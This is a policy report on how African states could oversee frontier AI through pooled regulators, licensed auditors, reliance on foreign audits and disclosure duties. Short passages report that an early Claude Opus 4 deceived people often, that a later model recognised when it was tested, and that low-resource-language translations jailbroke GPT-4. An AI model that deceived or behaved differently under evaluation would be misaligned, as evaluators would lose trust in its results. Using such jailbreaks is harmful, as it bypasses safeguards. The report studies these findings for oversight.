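National regulators keep the power to approve medicines for their own markets. The agency mainly coordinates assessments and inspections and supports regulators that lack specialists. If an AI agency followed this pattern, it could tell twelve governments that a model was unsafe, but each would decide for itself whether to act.

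A smaller scheme, ZaZiBoNa, began work much faster. In 2013 regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started assessing applications for new medicines together. They divide the scientific work and discuss a joint report, and then each regulator makes its own decision under its own law. The scheme needed no new treaty because no state gave up any power. But AI regulators have less leverage than this comparison suggests, because a drug company must submit its evidence before it can sell a drug.

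### Europe's lead authorities

The European Union uses a third method for personal data, the one that put Ireland in charge of so many cases. The lead authority sends the others a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if that fails. The lead authority must follow the Board's ruling.

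The decision applies across the whole bloc, but reaching it can be slow. Ireland opened its investigation into WhatsApp in December 2018, sent round a draft two years later and issued the final decision in September 2021. The case took 33 months, hardly less than Nigeria's consumer commission took with Meta. The disagreement between authorities took up about nine of those months. EU lawmakers have since set a 15-month deadline for most cross-border cases, extendable by a year, but it applies only from 2027.

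The system also works only if a company has a main office in the bloc. OpenAI had none in March 2023, so Italy's authority could act alone. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after improving its privacy notices and giving people a way to object to the use of their data in training. Its Irish subsidiary later took over responsibility for European users, so Ireland's authority would now normally lead.

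African states would have trouble copying the lead-authority system. A developer with no office on the continent would have no obvious lead authority. A developer that did open an office could choose the country with the most lenient regulator, and governments that wanted the jobs might compete to offer one. The states could instead assign companies to authorities by rotation, but a small authority might then have to oversee the largest developer.

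The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to supervise developers of general-purpose AI models, instead of relying on lead authorities. Even states with the resources of France and Germany agreed to pool this work.

### What a tenth of each budget would buy

Suppose twelve African authorities each gave a tenth of their yearly budget to a joint AI evaluation team. Kenya's would give about $670,000 and South Africa's about $610,000. Few others publish comparable figures, so assume the other ten each have a budget of $1 million and give $100,000. The total is about $2.3 million a year.

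| Yearly cost of the team | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Eight specialists in machine learning, security and biology, at $60,000 | 480,000 |
| Four lawyers and investigators, at $40,000 | 160,000 |
| Computing and access to models | 300,000 |
| Laboratory work and outside experts | 300,000 |
| Offices, travel, translation and administration | 260,000 |
| Reserve for court cases | 500,000 |
| **Total** | **2,000,000** |

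By these rough estimates of salaries and other costs, the pool would just cover the team. None of the twelve authorities could pay for it alone with a tenth of its budget. With $100,000, a small authority could hire one specialist and have $40,000 left for everything else.

The pool would only just cover the team. If competition from AI companies pushed the cost of each specialist to $120,000, the team would cost almost $2.5 million, about $200,000 more than the pool. The UK's AI Security Institute spends tens of millions of pounds a year, so nobody should expect the African team to match its work.

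Eight specialists working 220 days a year each could together carry out just under five tests a year of the kind described in the hard case. Without AI tools to shorten the tests, they would leave most new models unexamined.

The contributions would also be a burden. Kenya's share is about twice what its data protection office spends on investigations, excluding salaries, though it is little more than half of the office's publicity budget. South Africa's share would be about a sixth of what its regulator probably spends on data protection. That spending has to be estimated because the regulator's budget also covers access to information work.

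Access to the model would still be the main obstacle. Suppose that, in the hard case, a bloc raised the chance of a successful investigation from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance of compelling the company from 20 to 40 per cent, and the chances of success at the jurisdiction, decision and appeal stages by ten percentage points each. The overall chance would still be only about 2 per cent, up from about 0.2 per cent.

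Pooling would help more in the easy case of making a company name a representative. If several countries' banks held back payments at once and the chance of compelling the company rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the overall chance of success against a company that resisted to the end would rise from 34 to 51 per cent. The bloc would not need any of the eight specialists for this.

### Three designs

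| | Joint investigation, national decisions | Lead authority | Supranational regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | Staff from several authorities | One authority for all | The regulator's own staff |
| Who decides | Each state separately | The lead, with a board to settle disputes | The regulator |
| New law | An agreement between authorities, and power to share evidence | A treaty that makes one state's decision valid in the others | A treaty that transfers powers, and a regional court |
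| Likely time to set up | One to two years | Five years or more | Six to ten years |
| Main weakness | A state can settle or drop out | The lead may be slow or lenient | Governments may refuse to fund or obey it |
| Closest example | ZaZiBoNa | EU data protection | COMESA's competition commission |

The times are estimates based on the cases above. On present evidence, the first design suits Africa best, mainly because states can start it under existing laws. South Africa and Zimbabwe have signed an agreement that covers joint investigations, according to The Herald's *Zim, SA sign data protection agreement*. Nigeria signed memorandums with the Moroccan and Gambian authorities at the Abidjan meeting, according to Tech Hive Advisory. These agreements have not yet led to a joint case against a foreign developer.

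In a joint investigation of a chatbot, five authorities might send the developer the same questions on the same day, share the answers and write one report. Each would then issue an order with the same terms and deadline. The developer could still appeal in five courts, but it would face five prepared authorities with identical evidence, and local banks and internet providers in all five countries could act together.

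Officials would need legal permission to exchange files. The Malabo Convention and the 2010 ECOWAS act bind members of national authorities to professional secrecy. The convention also requires authorities to set up ways of cooperating with their counterparts in other countries, but it does not specify which confidential documents they may share. A short clause in each national law could do so.

The authorities should also agree in advance on how to handle settlements. When Nigeria's data protection commission settled with Meta, no other country had the evidence to continue the case. If partner authorities had held the same evidence and had a right to 30 days' notice of any deal, Meta would have gained less by settling with Nigeria alone.

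A lead authority or a supranational regulator would make sense later, for a narrow set of duties. Evaluating frontier models is the best candidate, because national authorities do almost none of this work now and none could afford it alone. COMESA's method could work for registration. Complaints about local lenders and schools should stay with national offices, which are closer to the people affected.

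### Sovereignty, free-riding and large members

Governments may object to foreigners deciding what happens in their countries. The Kenyan policy brief supports ratifying the Malabo Convention, but recommends a declaration that Kenya keeps sovereignty over national-security data. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS altogether in January 2025, according to the Institute for Security Studies, an African think-tank. Burkina Faso has Africa's oldest data protection authority, which is now outside the bloc.

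States could limit the regional regulator to foreign companies above a certain size and exclude their own ministries and police, so leaders would have less to fear from it. But it could then do nothing about government surveillance, which may harm more people than chatbots do. Other regional bodies, such as the ECOWAS court, would have to oversee governments. That court ruled in 2022 that Nigeria's suspension of Twitter was unlawful.

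A regional regulator might also protect members from trade threats, because no single minister could promise to drop the regulator's case. That protection depends on members negotiating trade together, since the United States could otherwise press each government separately to withdraw its support. ECOWAS leaders complained in July 2026 that members were signing bilateral trade agreements that could undermine their customs union.

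Members may free-ride because the regulator's work benefits them whether or not they pay. If one of the ten small contributors stopped sending its $100,000, the team would lose about 4 per cent of its income, but that member would lose almost nothing. ECOWAS funds its institutions from a levy on imports, yet its leaders expressed concern in July about members' persistent arrears.

Fees from companies would reduce the problem. If ten large developers each paid $50,000 a year to join a regional register, they would cover a quarter of the team's costs. The regulator would then depend partly on companies it supervises, but this would be less dangerous than the Nigerian commission's dependence on Meta, because companies would owe a fee set by law whatever the regulator decided. Members could also share the income only among states that had paid, and have the regulator's orders apply only in those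 states.

Foreign donors are the most likely alternative. The European Union and Germany supported the revision of the ECOWAS act, according to ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act*. The Abidjan Declaration welcomes such help only if it creates no new dependency. In September 2026 an official of the African Union's development agency said that at least 36 states had shown interest in technical help with data governance (allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités* (2026)), but those states may not be willing to give up powers or pay contributions to a regional regulator.

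Large members could dominate a regional regulator. Nigeria has about three-fifths of the people in ECOWAS, and its data protection commissioner opened the workshop where experts approved the revised act. If Nigeria led every case, the region would gain Nigeria's leverage but also adopt its approach to settlements. Europe's experience with Ireland is a reason to let other members overrule the lead, for example by a two-thirds vote with one vote per state.

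The opposite danger is that large members stay out. Nigeria's consumer commission has already beaten Meta on appeal without help, and a Nigerian minister could reasonably object to sharing the bargaining power of 235 million people with The Gambia. A joint investigation would require the least from such a state, because the state keeps control of its own decisions and fines. The other eleven members of ECOWAS have about 145 million people in total, enough to justify a $5 million testing programme on the earlier assumptions, but only if they act together.

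## Could third-party audits stand in for a state's own checks?

Third-party audits can do much of the investigating for a small state, including gathering evidence it cannot collect itself, but its officials still have to judge that evidence, decide the case, defend the decision on appeal and make the company comply. Nigeria and Kenya already rely on private firms to check how organisations handle personal data. A few specialist groups, mostly in the United States and Britain, test frontier models.

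### Nigeria's licensed firms

Section 33 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act* allows the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) to license private experts to audit organisations and report on their compliance. The NDPC's *NDP Act GAID 2025* (2025), a directive on applying the Act, divides important data controllers into three tiers. Controllers in the top two tiers must file an audit return every year, normally through a licensed firm.

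The figures below come from NDPC's *Nigeria Data Protection Commission Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed firms | 163 | 246 | 306 |
| Returns filed in the cycle ending that year | 3,451 | 4,691 | 3,327 |
| Returns per firm | 21 | 19 | 11 |
| Investigations by the commission | 177 | 213 | 146 |

A typical firm has five to ten employees, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria targets N13.8 billion in data protection revenue for 2025* (2025). At that size, the 306 firms employ about 1,500 to 3,000 people, at least thirteen times as many as South Africa's Information Regulator. Nigeria built this workforce in a few years without putting the auditors on the public payroll.

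The total number of returns is uncertain. The yearly figures add up to 11,469, but Nairametrics' *NDPC says Nigeria's data protection industry now worth N16.2 billion* (2026) reported just over 8,155. The lower total is only 13 more than the first two cycles combined, so it may leave out the latest cycle.

The audited organisation pays the auditor, as well as a filing fee of ₦100,000 to ₦1 million (about $70 to $700) to the commission. Some auditors reportedly charge ₦10 million to ₦20 million (up to about $14,000), especially to multinationals. Competition for this work is growing, since the number of returns per audit firm has halved in two years, and a firm that needs clients has a reason not to upset them.

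Some licensed auditors also sell advice. The law firm UUBO (2026) mentions its auditing licence in a guide to the filing duty and offers to help clients prepare their returns. Templars, the law firm that analysed the Meta order, also holds a licence and offers compliance help. A firm that helps a bank write its privacy policy and then audits the bank is partly checking its own work.

### Who checks the returns?

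The directive allows the commission to ask for more information after an organisation files a return, and to issue a certificate. The certificate proves only that the organisation filed, not that it obeyed the law. The annual report's chapter on audits gives the number of returns by year and sector, but not how many the commission checked or rejected.

The commission has checked whether organisations file. In August 2025 it gave 1,368 of them, including 795 financial institutions, 21 days to prove that they had filed returns for 2024 and met other duties, according to Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations Into Noncompliance With Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025). Officials can check whether an organisation has filed from their own records, much as they established that Meta had not filed for two years, but finding out whether a return is true takes far more work.

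Some evidence suggests that the audits miss a good deal. Financial firms filed 897 of the 2,224 returns in the sector breakdown, about 40 per cent. Yet the same annual report describes a trend among some financial institutions of opening accounts without customers' consent, and calls automated credit scoring without human review "quite notorious". This is only weak evidence against the auditors, because the offenders may be institutions that never filed.

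If the commission repeated a random 5 per cent of the 3,327 audits, at three working days each, it would need about 500 days a year, or only two to three people. A firm that files eleven returns a year would then have a 43 per cent chance of having at least one repeated in any year, and an 82 per cent chance over three years. A firm that approved returns without looking at the evidence would probably lose its licence within a few years, provided the commission was willing to take it away.

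The directive also covers foreign developers that target people in Nigeria, and its top tier includes any organisation that processes the personal data of more than 5,000 people in six months. A popular chatbot would easily pass that threshold. At the highest reported prices, registration, filing and the audit would cost a developer about $15,000 a year. Under the earlier assumptions about users and profits, a company would pay that to stay in any country with more than about 150,000 people.

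But the audit would mostly cover the developer's handling of personal data. The new template also includes questions about governance of technologies such as AI, according to Advocaat Law Practice's *What You Should Know About the New Data Protection Compliance Audit Regime*. A firm with ten employees could check whether a developer has a policy on AI, but it could not test whether the developer's model helps people make weapons.

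### Kenya's accredited auditors

Kenya's data protection office accredits auditors and publishes a list of them, but it has far fewer audits than Nigeria. In 2024/25 it aimed to audit 30 public bodies and 20 private ones, and audited 31 and 15. In the annual report published by the Office of the Auditor-General, it said it fell short because some private organisations could not afford accredited auditors. The data protection office has drafted regulations on accrediting auditors and conducting audits.

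With 46 audits a year, Kenya's office could plausibly read every report closely. Nigeria's system covers far more organisations, so the commission would need seven or eight full-time staff to spend even half a day on each return. Audits also put the most strain on small firms' budgets. Juma and Faturoti warn that the general cost of complying with data protection law may already be too much for small and medium-sized businesses.

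A frontier developer could easily afford an audit in Kenya. A law that required audits only for companies above a high revenue threshold would spare the local firms that cannot pay. The difficulty is finding qualified auditors and getting the developer to give them access.

### Who audits frontier models?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures abilities that could make an AI model dangerous, including how long and complex a task an AI agent can complete. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or pursues hidden goals. Developers also hire specialists to test whether models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government.

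Auditors have influenced developers. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version. No regulator ordered this, and Apollo could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the early one.

The company being audited sets the terms. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An auditor that takes no money can still fear losing access to the next model. In April 2025, METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. In its report on GPT-5 that August, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

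Giving auditors more time would not solve every problem. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before its release in February 2026, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model recognised so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think its good behaviour proved much. An official in Lilongwe who read only that Apollo had found no significant evidence of misalignment could easily mistake this for a clean result.

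*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on a system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. If auditors and regulators adopted the levels, a small authority could judge an audit's depth from its level.

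Access also varies between developers. xAI did not publish a safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, although its main competitors usually did so for their models. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because testers don't need the developer's help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025, and a pooled African team could do the same.

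Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. A law signed in July 2026 requires one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will help a small country only if it can see the results.

### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Regulatory reliance means using another authority's assessment as a basis for one's own decision. Medicines regulators do this routinely because few have the resources to review every drug from scratch.

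The World Health Organization (WHO) began its prequalification programme in 2001. Its experts review a manufacturer's evidence and inspect the factories, at first mainly for medicines against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Since 2013, manufacturers have been able to let the WHO share its full confidential reports with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days. The national officials check that the product is the same one the WHO assessed, consider local conditions such as how clinics store it, and remain responsible for the decision.

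Relying on a foreign regulator's review does not always remove the need for local tests. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on RTS,S, a malaria vaccine meant for use outside Europe. The WHO then asked for pilot programmes, partly to learn whether African clinics could deliver all four doses and whether some possible safety problems were real. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi started vaccinating in 2019, after their own regulators had authorised the vaccine, and the WHO recommended wider use in 2021. The European agency had reviewed the laboratory and clinical evidence, but the remaining questions could be answered only by using the vaccine in the three countries.

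AI meets few of the conditions that make this system work:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Others trust the assessor | The WHO assesses regulators against a common scale | Partly; a few respected testers, but no common scale |
| The relying authority sees the full report | Yes, with the manufacturer's consent | Rarely; usually a published summary |
| The tested product is the one on sale | Inspectors check factories, and manufacturers report changes | Partly; developers update models and safeguards often |
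| The test answers the local question | Mostly, sometimes after local pilots | Yes for weapons; often no for local languages and uses |
| The product needs permission before sale | Yes | No |
| Somebody reports problems after the sale | Yes, though many cases go unreported | Partly; some laws now require incident reports |

The lack of a permission requirement matters most, because drug companies are willing to share their reports because they need permission. A small state therefore needs a law that requires developers to share the audit report, and a penalty that works inside the country.

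Relying on others' assessments would not be new to African data protection authorities. Nigeria's Act lets the commission rely on a foreign authority's decision that another country protects personal data adequately, if that authority considered similar factors. But the Act also requires the National Assembly's approval before Nigeria adopts international certification schemes for data transfers as a national standard. An AI law should specify whether the regulator may accept foreign audits, or a developer could challenge the practice in court.

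Companies want reliance too. At a meeting in Nairobi, representatives of businesses including Safaricom, Visa and Amazon's cloud division asked African regulators to recognise each other's compliance documents, according to NDPC. This would save companies from preparing separate documents for each country. Regulators could offer this recognition in exchange for, for example, earlier or fuller access to a developer's audit reports.

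### What other governments already make developers disclose

Laws in three American states and the European Union require developers to produce documents that a small country could use. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines for California and New York.

| Law | What large developers must produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, risk measures and reports of serious incidents | Mainly the European AI Office, in confidence |
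| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | The public for the framework; a state office for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public for the framework; the state for incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Depends on how the state applies the law |

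A small state can read the public documents. The confidential ones are harder to get, but European secrecy rules bind officials and would not stop a developer from sharing its own report. Article 78 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. A regional body could sign one for all its members.

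A duty to hand over copies could read like this:

1. **Who.** This duty applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI service to people in this country and earned more than $500 million worldwide last year.
2. **Documents.** When the company gives a safety framework, model evaluation or audit report to an authority in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois, it must give our authority the same document within five working days.
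3. **Incidents.** When it reports an incident to any of those authorities, it must send us the report the same day.
4. **Version.** It must tell us which version of the model people here use, and how that version and its safeguards differ from the ones in the document.
5. **Omissions.** It may remove a passage only if another country's law forbids it to share the passage, and must tell us which law.
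6. **Secrecy.** Our officials must keep confidential documents secret, and may share them only with regulators bound by the same rule.
7. **Consequence.** A company that fails to send a document, or knowingly sends a false one, may be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide revenue. If it still does not comply, banks and mobile-money companies must hold back payments to it until it does.

The draft has the four parts Schwab and colleagues look for in an incident-reporting duty: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Its $500 million threshold matches the one in California and New York, so nearly every company it covers would already have documents to copy. The fifth point allows for orders like the one that, in June 2026, stopped Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models.

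Enforcing this duty is much more likely to succeed than enforcement based on a state's own model test. An authority might have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that a document is missing, a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the next three steps, an 80 per cent chance of winning on appeal and a 50 per cent chance of compelling the company to comply. Multiplied together, these rough estimates give about a 28 per cent chance of success against a company that resists to the end, compared with 0.2 per cent for the test. If four in ten companies sent the documents when first asked, the overall chance would be about 57 per cent.

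The state would see only what richer governments chose to ask for. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that California's law and the European one define reportable harm differently. Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report separately, or requires reports of near misses. California's law also focuses on catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to pregnant women in Hausa might harm a few people in each of many towns without triggering a report.

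The foreign laws could also disappear. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge US states' AI laws in court. If California's law were struck down, developers would have no California documents to copy to smaller countries. A smaller country could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep sending the same kinds of document for three years after a foreign law ends, but enforcing that would depend on its own leverage over them.

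### When the audited company pays

The strongest evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent.

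The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. The regulator needed no new legal limits and few extra staff, so better rules for auditors partly made up for its lack of capacity.

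Nigeria could copy this design. The commission already collects a filing fee through an online portal. It could collect the audit fee there too, then pick the firm and pay it. Some licensed firms would object to losing clients they had worked to win. Organisations might reasonably worry that a randomly chosen firm would know nothing about their business, but the commission could choose at random from firms with experience in the sector.

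Random assignment would work less well for frontier models, because only a handful of groups can audit them. If there were three qualified auditors, a developer would soon know them all, and each auditor would hope to stay on good terms with the developer. The fixed fee and the repeated tests would still help. A government institute, such as Britain's, could repeat a sample of the tests, and a small state could give more weight to the audits the institute had checked.

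### Languages and uses that foreign audits leave out

Some evidence shows that safeguards can fail badly in local languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 refused almost all of the English versions but gave harmful answers to about half of those in Zulu, which millions of South Africans speak. Developers have improved their models since then, but a state cannot tell from an English-language audit whether safeguards have improved in its people's languages.

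Audits of general models also cannot predict how a particular ministry will use one. The best evidence comes from older systems built for a single purpose. The auditing organisation Eticas examined a national system in Latin America that used 280 pieces of information about each child to score 3.9 million children for the risk of harm. It found that in practice the system mostly detected poverty and often scored children whose data had not been used to train it. No test in a developer's laboratory would have found these problems, because they came from local records and how officials used them.

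Third-party audits of AI systems are rare in Africa. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published over ten years on AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, where the closest work was a set of lighter assessments that Eticas carried out with the German development agency GIZ. By contrast, the UK government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024.

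Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding rather than a lack of capacity, arguing that auditors will appear once somebody has to pay for audits. Both work in the business they want governments and donors to fund, so they have an interest in this conclusion. In Nigeria, the number of licensed firms almost doubled between 2023 and 2025 under compulsory filing, which supports their claim that more auditors will appear. It doesn't show that those firms could test a frontier model, which is much harder to learn than advising a bank on privacy.

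One proposal is for development banks and charities to make an independent audit a condition of funding AI projects. A funder can withhold payment from a supplier, as a government can under its own contracts. If a donor spends $5 million on a chatbot for rural clinics, a $100,000 audit in the local languages would add 2 per cent to the cost. The health ministry could ask for the audit before it accepts the system.

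The condition would have to require that audits be published. The government that commissioned the child-welfare audit received it in March 2020 and never released it, and a second Eticas audit, of a system that matched job seekers to vacancies, also stayed secret. Auditors can also fail to get access, as Amnesty International did when it tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to decide who gets welfare.

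### Reading an audit

A small authority does not need to be able to repeat an audit, but it has to know what the audit covered. A lawyer or an inspector with a few weeks' training could ask most of these questions:

- Did the auditor test the same version of the model that people here use?
- How many days did the auditor have, and with the safeguards on or off?
- Could the auditor read the model's reasoning and the company's own test results?
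- Who paid, and could the company change the report or delay it?
- Which languages and uses did the tests cover?
- Did the model appear to know that it was in a test?
- What result would have counted as a failure?

The last two often need a specialist. An authority that cannot hire one could ask a university or a regional team for a few days' help with each important report.

The workload would be manageable. If ten developers each sent one safety framework, five model reports and one audit a year, an authority would receive 70 documents. At two days each, reading them would take 140 working days, which is less than a year's work for one person. In the earlier hard case, testing a single model took 360 staff days.

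The official who reads the reports must also be able to act on them. If an audit found that a chatbot's safeguards failed in Bemba, the Zambian authority could warn the public the same day, ask hospitals to stop using the chatbot, or order the developer to fix it. A warning would cost almost nothing, and the state already supervises the hospitals. Only the order would require the developer's cooperation, and the authority could strengthen its case by showing the developer its own auditor's report.
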